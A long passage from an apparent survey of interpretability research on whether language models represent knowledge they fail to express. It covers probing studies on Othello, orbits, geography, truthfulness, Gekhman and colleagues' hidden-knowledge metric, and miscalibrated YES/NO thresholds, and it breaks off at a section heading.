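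A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the training data contain very little information about that mass, while the comparison method was given it. This could explain a good part of the failure to predict the strength of the force. It doesn't explain the poor predictions of force vectors in our solar system, because the researchers had rescaled those vectors so that the planet's mass dropped out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion carries much more information about the masses, and the formula was still wrong.

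*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) gives a more hopeful explanation of the orbit result. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of thousands of separate tokens, with no information that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. Transformers can learn the Newtonian model when a few general assumptions are built in, such as smoothness in space and a focus on recent time steps. The number of past positions a transformer receives also affects which model it learns. If this explanation is right, the orbit result shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good representation, but training on prediction can still produce one.

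Vafa and colleagues ran a more general version of the test on Othello. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, fine-tuned a pretrained model on 100 examples, and recorded its predictions for other positions. They repeated this 100 times with new labels. A model that relies on the board position should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often make different predictions for lists that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on 20 million games brought no benefit on this test and made the model more likely to give different boards the same prediction.

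The boards that the model treated as the same tended to have the same legal moves. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board. The model often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They write that the model recovers "enough of" the board to work out what comes next.

This result is compatible with the 99.6 percent accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probe because the two tests measure different things. The probe's accuracy is per square, and if errors were independent, a 0.4 percent error rate on each of 64 squares would leave about 77 percent of boards entirely correct. The probe is also trained on many labelled boards, while the random-label test measures what the model does by default after 100 examples. A model can hold a nearly complete board in its hidden states and still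 use a coarser grouping when it learns a new task.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes the coarser grouping to the training signal. The part of each update that comes directly from predicting the next move favours features that help predict that move. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so this part of the update doesn't train the model to distinguish them.

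The lesson for post-training is that light fine-tuning draws on whatever structure pretraining favoured, which may not be the structure the developer has in mind. The failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that the orbit model has no representation of force, because in the biography experiments fine-tuning also failed to bring out facts that a model had certainly memorised.

### From small worlds to ordinary text

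Ordinary text doesn't follow a complete set of known rules, but some of what it describes has a definite structure that researchers can check. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the base versions of Llama 2, Meta's language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, represent places and dates. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model, saved the hidden state at each name's last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these states.

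For the largest model, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places around the world that it hadn't seen in training, 0.86 on places in the United States, and only 0.36 on places in New York City, many of which are obscure. For the smallest model, it reached 0.88 on the world and 0.22 on New York. Probes for dates also worked, with an R² of 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Adding a question about the location before the name made hardly any difference, so the model seems to retrieve the information even without being asked.

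The probe might be supplying some of the geography itself. If the model represented only which country a place is in, a probe trained on thousands of coordinates could still learn where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France, which would produce a respectable score. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the missing countries. The probe usually put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. So the model represents some geography beyond country labels, but the probe had also been supplying some. When they left out New York boroughs, the error rose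 from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing.

Gurnee and Tegmark also have some evidence that the model uses this information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of creative works. When they gave the model prompts that stated a title and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", setting the neuron to different values changed the decade it predicted. This is a much smaller demonstration than the Othello edits, with one neuron and a few famous works, and they describe a broader world model as a conjecture. A model can represent where Paris is without representing how events there unfold. But these are base models, so the places and dates in their hidden states did not come from post-training.

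Experiments on small worlds don't show how much of a large model resembles the Othello board and how much resembles the map of Manhattan. Size alone may not determine the answer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave several large language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, with a compression score of 0.21. GPT-4 had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible for the inconsistency.

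The training text in these experiments is also all true, unlike web text, and scaling up would not change that. Every game in Othello-GPT's random training set obeyed the rules, and every invented person had one birthday. A model that represented these worlds correctly could make the best possible predictions by expressing what it represented. In web text, the best prediction is sometimes a popular misconception. We would most expect a base model to represent one thing and express another in that situation, which can't arise when all the text is true.

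## Comparing internal states with answers to the same factual questions

Researchers compare a probe of a model's hidden states with the model's output on the same factual questions to see whether the hidden states distinguish right answers that the output misses. The output can be scored in several ways, and the result depends heavily on which score they choose.

### Asking a model whether an answer is true

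In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a score called P(True). They first sampled an answer from a model. They then showed the model the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

This is an output probability, so it counts as expression, but it can differ from the probability of generating the answer. A model might almost never generate an obscure author's name and still give "true" a high probability once the name is in the prompt.

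Nearly all the experiments used pretrained models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 50 percent. With 20 examples, it roughly matched how often the answers were right, and answers with a P(True) above 50 percent were right much more often than the model's answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than AUC, so the base model could already rank its right answers above its wrong ones to some extent without them.

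P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five of the model's own attempts at the question. Models of every size judged answers more accurately when the answers were sampled from smaller models. A model's own mistakes are hard for it to detect because they are wrong answers to which it assigns a high probability.

### Looking for truth without labels

P(True) relies on the output, which may repeat a misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to bypass both the output and human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records a hidden state for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word.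 It then trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises that. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The researchers needed labels only at the end, to decide whether a high output from the probe meant "true" or "false".

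*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports tests of six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, a probe trained on the models' internal states without labels averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' output probabilities, adjusted so that the two answers came out equally often, reached 67.2 percent. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent.

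GPT-J is a base model, so its figures are more relevant to the argument about post-training. Its adjusted output probabilities scored 56.0 percent, the unsupervised probe 61.7 and the labelled probe 78.1. The large gap between the labelled probe and the output may overstate how much information the model leaves unexpressed, because many of these tasks are classification and the probe also learns from the labels what the task is. The output scores came from prompts with no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

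Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the unsupervised probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In that case, the prompt changed what the model expressed, but the probe could still recover the information from its hidden states.

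Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The loss rewards consistency, but properties other than truth can also be consistent. Any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, can be represented by a value h that is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gets a loss of exactly zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, even though the property can be unrelated to whether the answer is true.

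The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

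The Alice result is more worrying for anyone studying web text, because a model has to represent what people believe to predict what they write, and a popular belief may be a more prominent feature than the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weak point as an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left after removing the "Yes"/"No" difference.

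The objection is to the search method and doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the hidden states, the prompts separated mainly by Alice's opinion, but within each group they still separated by the actual review. A probe trained on labels could have found this separation by review. Labels settle which feature the probe finds, but the probe may also learn facts from the labels.

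### Where the signal is in an answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) used labelled probes on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions freely, and the researchers trained the probes to predict whether each answer was right. Earlier studies had usually read the hidden state at the last token of the response or prompt. Orgad and colleagues read it at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

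The choice of which token to probe made a large difference. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, probes had an AUC of 0.71 on the last generated token and 0.85 on the exact answer. The best logit-based score, the lowest value among the exact answer's tokens, reached 0.75, and P(True) reached 0.74. Anyone who had probed only the last token would have concluded that the hidden states held less information than the output.

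The probe's lead over the output varied a lot between models and tasks. On the same trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's probe reached 0.83 and its best logit score was 0.79, a much smaller difference. On mathematics problems, Mistral's probe reached 0.92 and its best logit score was 0.71.

These AUCs may partly reflect how hard the questions are for the model. A probe on the last token of the question, before Mistral had generated any answer, already reached 0.76 on TriviaQA. With no answer to judge, it was probably detecting whether Mistral tends to get that kind of question right. A probe can raise its AUC across many questions by separating easy ones from hard ones, even if the model doesn't represent the correct answer to a hard one.

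The probes also failed to transfer between different kinds of task. A probe trained on one dataset usually scored above 0.5 on the others, but the best logit score, which needs no training, did about as well. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the logit score, the probes had little advantage left except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one. Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar when they fine-tuned a model to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia alone, the model had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.61 on a story-completion task.

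In their last experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved on all three tasks. The gains were small where the model was usually right, but in some cases reached 30 to 40 percentage points where it mostly gave the same wrong answer or alternated between several answers.

Some of that contrast comes from the grouping of the questions. If a group contains only questions that the model mostly gets wrong, choosing its most frequent answer is bound to do badly. But a random pick would find an answer that turns up once in 30 samples only about 3 percent of the time, so the probe must have used real information to find it. Differences in difficulty between questions can't easily explain that result, since all 30 responses answer the same question.

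### Measuring knowledge one question at a time

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a whole study around comparisons within a question. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is like an AUC for a single question. A probe can't raise K by detecting that a question is easy, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question.

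The definition works with any way of scoring answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain. The study used a linear probe as the internal score and compared it with three external scores. The first is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for length, since longer answers multiply more numbers below 1. The third is P(True).

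For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of answer | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
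| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. When the answers are ranked by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" is above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is last. The right answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves "Volvo" above only two wrong answers.

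P(True) does better, getting five of the eight pairs right. It scores "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", and "Volvo" above "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, which counts as a miss. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so it gets all eight pairs right.

This is a clear example, but it also shows how little K requires. The probe's scores are meant to be probabilities of being correct, and all six are below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude every answer, including the right ones. "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group", at 0.080 to 0.065. With six candidates, random scores would put the two right answers on top one time in 15, so the evidence has to come from the average over many questions.

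### The questions and the precautions

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 test questions per model, drawn from facts in the Wikidata database. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these kinds of questions because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A model could sometimes guess a country's capital, because there are only about 200 capital cities.

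For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. If the database's answer wasn't among them, which happened for 64 percent of questions, they added it. Sampling from the model produces wrong answers that are hard to tell from the correct one, such as BMW when the answer is Volvo. If Volvo had been compared only with random companies, every scoring method might have ranked it first.

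Another language model judged which answers were right. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99 percent. That figure overstates the judge's reliability because almost all the sampled answers were wrong and easy to reject. For manufacturers, about 9 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The main danger was that the probe might learn the facts itself. For example, it could use a training question about one of an author's books to judge a test question about another. The researchers therefore kept the people, products and works in the training questions out of the test. They also trained ordinary classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, or on the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers assigned to tokens before any layer processes them. These classifiers got 49 to 51 percent on a balanced test where guessing gives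 50, so the training facts were of no use in the test. The probe on the hidden states got 64 percent, which is still not a high score.

The researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. If they had used all of the model's answers, most of the wrong ones would have come from questions it couldn't answer, and the probe might have learned to recognise those questions rather than wrong answers.

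### How large the gap was

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three main models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B, 48 percent for Mistral 7B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. These are relative differences, so if the best external score had a K of 0.5, a 40 percent gap would put the probe at 0.7. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, found a gap of 12.5 percent, close to the gap for Llama, a model a quarter of its size. It isn't clear from four models whether size matters.

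P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it is the main reason Llama's gap is small. Llama's probe had a much larger lead over the two scores based on the probability of generating the answer than over P(True). A good part of what looks like hidden information in Llama is therefore available from its output when the model is asked to check an answer instead of producing one.

Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound, since a better probe might find more. But a better prompt might also raise the external scores and narrow the gap. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used a single prompt with no examples and no list of alternative answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found that such a list helps. Controlling for the surface form of the answers could also narrow the gap, if the probe benefits from differences in how right and wrong answers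 are written.

### Right answers that the model never gives

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For these questions, the researchers checked how the probe scored the right answer, which they had added. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it in any sample. The figure was 7.2 percent when the researchers counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

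This result is less surprising when there are few competing answers. If a model gives only five different wrong answers, a random ranking will put the added answer first a sixth of the time. Wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 overall, so chance should rarely produce this result on a typical question. Some lists are as short as the one for the Volvo B58, though, so chance could still explain some of the 9 percent.

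The next table shows the results when the researchers used these scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. For the last column, they added the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing.

| Model | Gap in K | Greedy answer | Chosen by probability | Chosen by probe | Probe, right answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 22.1% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
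| Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Average | 40% | 21.2% | 22.3% | 23.7% | 32.0% |

On average, the probe raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. This is a small gain for 1,000 samples, and choosing the most probable answer achieved nearly half of it. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the strongest external score. Accuracy rose to 32.0 percent when the right answer was supplied, which shows that the probe often recognised it. Reaching that accuracy in practice would require a way to make the model propose the answer.

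Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe. This can happen because K counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. Suppose there are two right answers and three wrong ones. If one right answer ranks first and the other last, K is 3/6 and the choice is correct. If a wrong answer ranks first and the two right ones follow, K is 4/6 but the choice is wrong. So a 57 percent gap doesn't mean that a model could answer 57 percent more questions.

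The samples contained at least one right answer for 44.3 percent of questions, but the probe picked out a right answer for far fewer. Some of the right answers in the samples were probably lucky guesses.

### A gap that survived post-training

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma because those are the models that people use. The study is often relevant to arguments about base models, but the gap it measured between what a model represents and what it expresses remained after post-training. This is direct evidence against the strong form of the claim that post-training closes that gap.

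The researchers didn't run the pretrained versions, so we can't tell whether post-training made the gap between internal states and answers smaller or larger. They suggest that post-training might even cause some of it. Post-training may concentrate probability on one answer, so that others that used to be plausible almost never appear, or it may favour fluent answers over accurate ones.

Some independent evidence supports the idea of concentration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models' probabilities looked badly calibrated after RLHF, and that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. We would expect this result if RLHF had mostly exaggerated preferences the models already had.

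But exaggeration can't explain all of the study's results. If post-training made probable answers more probable and improbable ones less probable without changing their order, right answers might disappear from the samples, but K would stay the same. A lower K requires some wrong answers to be more probable than right ones. Either post-training changed the order, perhaps by rewarding style, or the base model already ranked them that way.

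### Facts with a known training history

A model may fail to give a fact because it never encountered that fact in training. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *LUMOS* by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training text. They searched the pretraining text for named entities and wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages that mentioned them. Some of these real entities appeared exactly once, like the invented people with a single biography each, whose facts a small model memorised but couldn't use to answer questions.

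On questions about these rare entities, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model answered 54 percent correctly, and a linear probe for correctness scored 84 percent. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 63 percent without changing its weights, so the model already had some information about the entities that it had not expressed. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68 percent correctly, and the probe again scored 84 percent.

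The difference between 84 and 54 can't be read as the amount of hidden knowledge. Ye and colleagues warn that their measures aren't directly comparable. For frequently mentioned entities, the smaller model answered 87 percent correctly while the probe scored 82, and the same subtraction would imply that the model expressed more than it represented. A probe can also score well by detecting that an answer is wrong, which doesn't show that the model represents the right one. Gekhman and colleagues make this point about earlier studies too, which is why they rank all the candidate answers to a question.

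### What a request calls for

A model might also represent information other than facts without expressing it. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model, before it starts to respond, represents which abilities a request calls for. They sorted requests into eight classes using three yes-no labels: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it takes any calculation or comparison, and whether carrying out the request would change something in the world. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no calculation or comparison, and answering it changes nothing in the world.

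Probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests read the hidden state at the last prompt token in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time. When the same models were given the definitions and four examples and asked to classify the requests in words, they were right 54 to 69 percent of the time.

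Simple classifiers that used only the text of the requests also beat the models' answers. They reached 83 to 86 percent after training on the same 1,600 labels as the probes, so beating the answers does not by itself show that a model has hidden knowledge. Much of the difference must arise because the probes learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the models had only four when they answered. Llama's results fit this explanation. Its answers were nearly as accurate as the probe on whether a request changes something (98 against 99 percent) but far less accurate on whether it needs outside information (79 against 97 percent), where the right label depends more on the researchers' definitions.

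Results on 220 requests with misleading wording are better evidence that the hidden states add something. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probes got all three labels right on 58 to 62 percent of these requests, and the text-only classifiers on 36 to 39 percent, so the models represented something about the requests beyond their wording. Choo and colleagues didn't report how well the models classified the misleading requests in words, and on the main test they scored only the generated labels. The output probabilities might have ranked the right labels higher than the generated labels suggest, for example if the model's cut-off between two labels was in the wrong place.

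## How much of the gap is already visible in the output probabilities

Choo and colleagues scored only the labels that their models generated, so a badly placed cut-off could explain part of the gap they found. The same problem can affect any comparison between a probe and generated text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied it using logic questions with one-word answers and found that most of what a probe could read was already in the output probabilities. How much this finding matters depends on what a probe's score can reflect besides the model.

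### Why a successful probe can mislead

A probe has its own weights and training labels, so it may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't represent tags made up after it was trained, so a probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

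A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the flexible one could have got far more of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. Cutting the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

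*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on models' internals, still gives control tasks as its standard check on probes, but they have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

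Because truth is a property of whole statements, memorising random labels for one set of statements wouldn't help a probe with new ones. The greater danger is that the probe learns facts or patterns in the dataset that carry over to the test. Gekhman and colleagues took precautions against this, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes controls of this kind as a discipline that research on probe directions lacks.

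A probe can also pick up surface cues, such as the length of an answer. The hidden state contains that information, but anyone could get it from the text without the model.

Even when a probe reads the right property, the model may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed a property, such as part of speech, from a model's hidden states and then measured how well the model predicted words. Removing a property that probes read easily didn't always hurt the predictions much. In a different experiment, researchers used a probe to adjust hidden states and improved a model's subject-verb agreement, so models use some of what probes find.

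### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues used 600 short logical arguments, made from 30 proof structures with 20 topics each. Each argument had a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually a negation. This gave 1,200 conclusions to check, half of them valid. The prompt listed the premises and one candidate conclusion and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, so the style or length of the answer couldn't reveal whether it was right.

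When given the checks, Qwen3-0.6B, a post-trained model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, always tested on a proof structure that was missing from the probe's training data.

The researchers then looked at the logits of the two answer words:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

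If the model has to choose between the two words, it picks YES whenever this margin is above zero. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, without any probe or training. But it was positive in all 1,200 checks, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always chose YES. Its output probabilities distinguished valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, but its answers didn't because the cut-off of zero was too low.

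Villuri and colleagues therefore replaced the threshold of zero with a fitted one. They fitted it on 29 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. The fitted threshold was about 2.93. Because a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, an answer now counted as YES only if YES was at least about 19 times as probable as NO.

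Placing the threshold at the median margin worked just as well. This method needs no labels, but it requires a batch of similar questions and the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid, which a user would rarely have. Estimating the offset from prompts with placeholder text reached only 55.9 percent.

The margin is a kind of linear probe whose weights come from the model's output table. Along the direction of those weights, the two classes were 75 percent as far apart as along the best probe direction. The direction was therefore roughly right, and the threshold contributed much more to the gap.

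### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than guessing.

| Case | YES-NO margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | About equally low | Neither of these |

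Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic checks. The probe also outperforms the output-probability margin by 0.076 (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096), so some of the information does not appear in the output probabilities. Only that part could count as hidden knowledge, because the output probabilities already contain the rest.

"Absent" is the hardest of these to establish. A linear probe can miss information that is there, as the probe for disc colour did on Othello-GPT. A model may also not represent an answer when the question ends, but work it out later. When Qwen3-0.6B could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering the logic checks, it got 90.2 percent right, compared with 81 percent using a better threshold.

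### Plausible conclusions and a maze

The logic checks contain surface cues, since an invalid conclusion may sound odd even to someone who hasn't read the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the input. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still well above chance. For negated conclusions, it was 0.933 without the premises. Much of the probe's success therefore has little to do with logic, and the same may be true of the margin.

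The most convincing results come from 46 invalid conclusions that use the same words as the valid ones but swap who does what. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises to some extent.

The researchers wrote a second task, about an ant on a grid, to remove the plausibility cue altogether. The prompt lists the ant's moves and proposes a final position. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

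Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as absent. Reassuringly, 1,600 labelled trials weren't enough for the probe to score well when there was almost no signal. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

They describe the short-path result as a miniature version of the logic result, but the proportions are quite different. The margin scored 0.087 above guessing and the probe 0.204 above, so less than half of the signal the probe could read appeared in the margin. In this task, which has the best protection against surface cues, the small model's gap looks more like concealment than miscalibration. The signal is weak, though, and a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fits the threshold account better. Its maze margin reached 0.799,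 and fitting a threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 percent.

### Larger models and worked examples

The next table gives the logic results for three sizes of Qwen3. "Free answer" means the model could generate any text, and "forced choice" means the software compared only YES and NO.

| Model | Free answer | Forced choice | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | With fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
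| 0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 4B model already had a good threshold, so fitting a new one gained nothing. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in its free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, so scoring only the text would have made the larger model seem worse at logic.

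The probe beat the margin by only about 0.01 in both larger models. It still picked up a little that the answers missed, since it was right on 63 percent of the 82 checks that the 4B model got wrong.

The offset also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and their order across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUC of the margin changed much less. The threshold account failed when the answers were arbitrary letters. In one such arrangement, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, which no choice of threshold can correct. The output probabilities contained the information, but the model had attached it to the wrong letter.

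Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to 81.4 percent, about the same as the 81.0 percent it reached with the fitted threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while its AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples evidently helped mostly by moving the threshold. They also reordered some conclusions, since the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79.

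### The offset before post-training

If post-training closed the gap between what a model represents and what it expresses, the base model should have a badly placed threshold and the post-trained model a better one. Villuri and colleagues checked the base versions of two of their models. The small base model's margin had an AUC of 0.91 but was already offset 2.6 standard deviations toward YES, and nearly all its answers were YES. The 4B base model had an offset of only −0.2 standard deviations and answered 91.4 percent of the checks correctly.

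Post-training did not remove the small model's offset, and the 4B model had hardly any to begin with. This is some evidence against the claim that post-training closes the gap, although it comes from two models from one family on one task. The results also don't support blaming post-training for the gap. The small model's offset was larger after post-training, at 4.6 standard deviations, but the base models had a different prompt format, and the format matters a lot. With the base model's prompt, the post-trained small model's margin AUC dropped to 0.60, while the post-trained 4B model's was still 0.981.

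### Cues in freely written answers

Most earlier studies let models write their own answers and trained probes to predict which were right. Villuri and colleagues also had the models write the conclusions themselves and trained probes on them. They compared these probes with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

With correctness labels based on keywords, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two strong language models judged correctness instead, the features reached 0.947 and the 4B model's probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot without looking inside the network. The keyword labels inflated the probes' scores because whether an answer contained the expected keywords depended partly on its surface form.

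This is a good reason to compare every probe with a classifier given only the text. But it doesn't show that all earlier probes relied on such cues. Gekhman and colleagues' text classifiers did no better than chance, and Orgad and colleagues' probe improved the choice among answers to the same question.

### Why a threshold can't explain the factual gap

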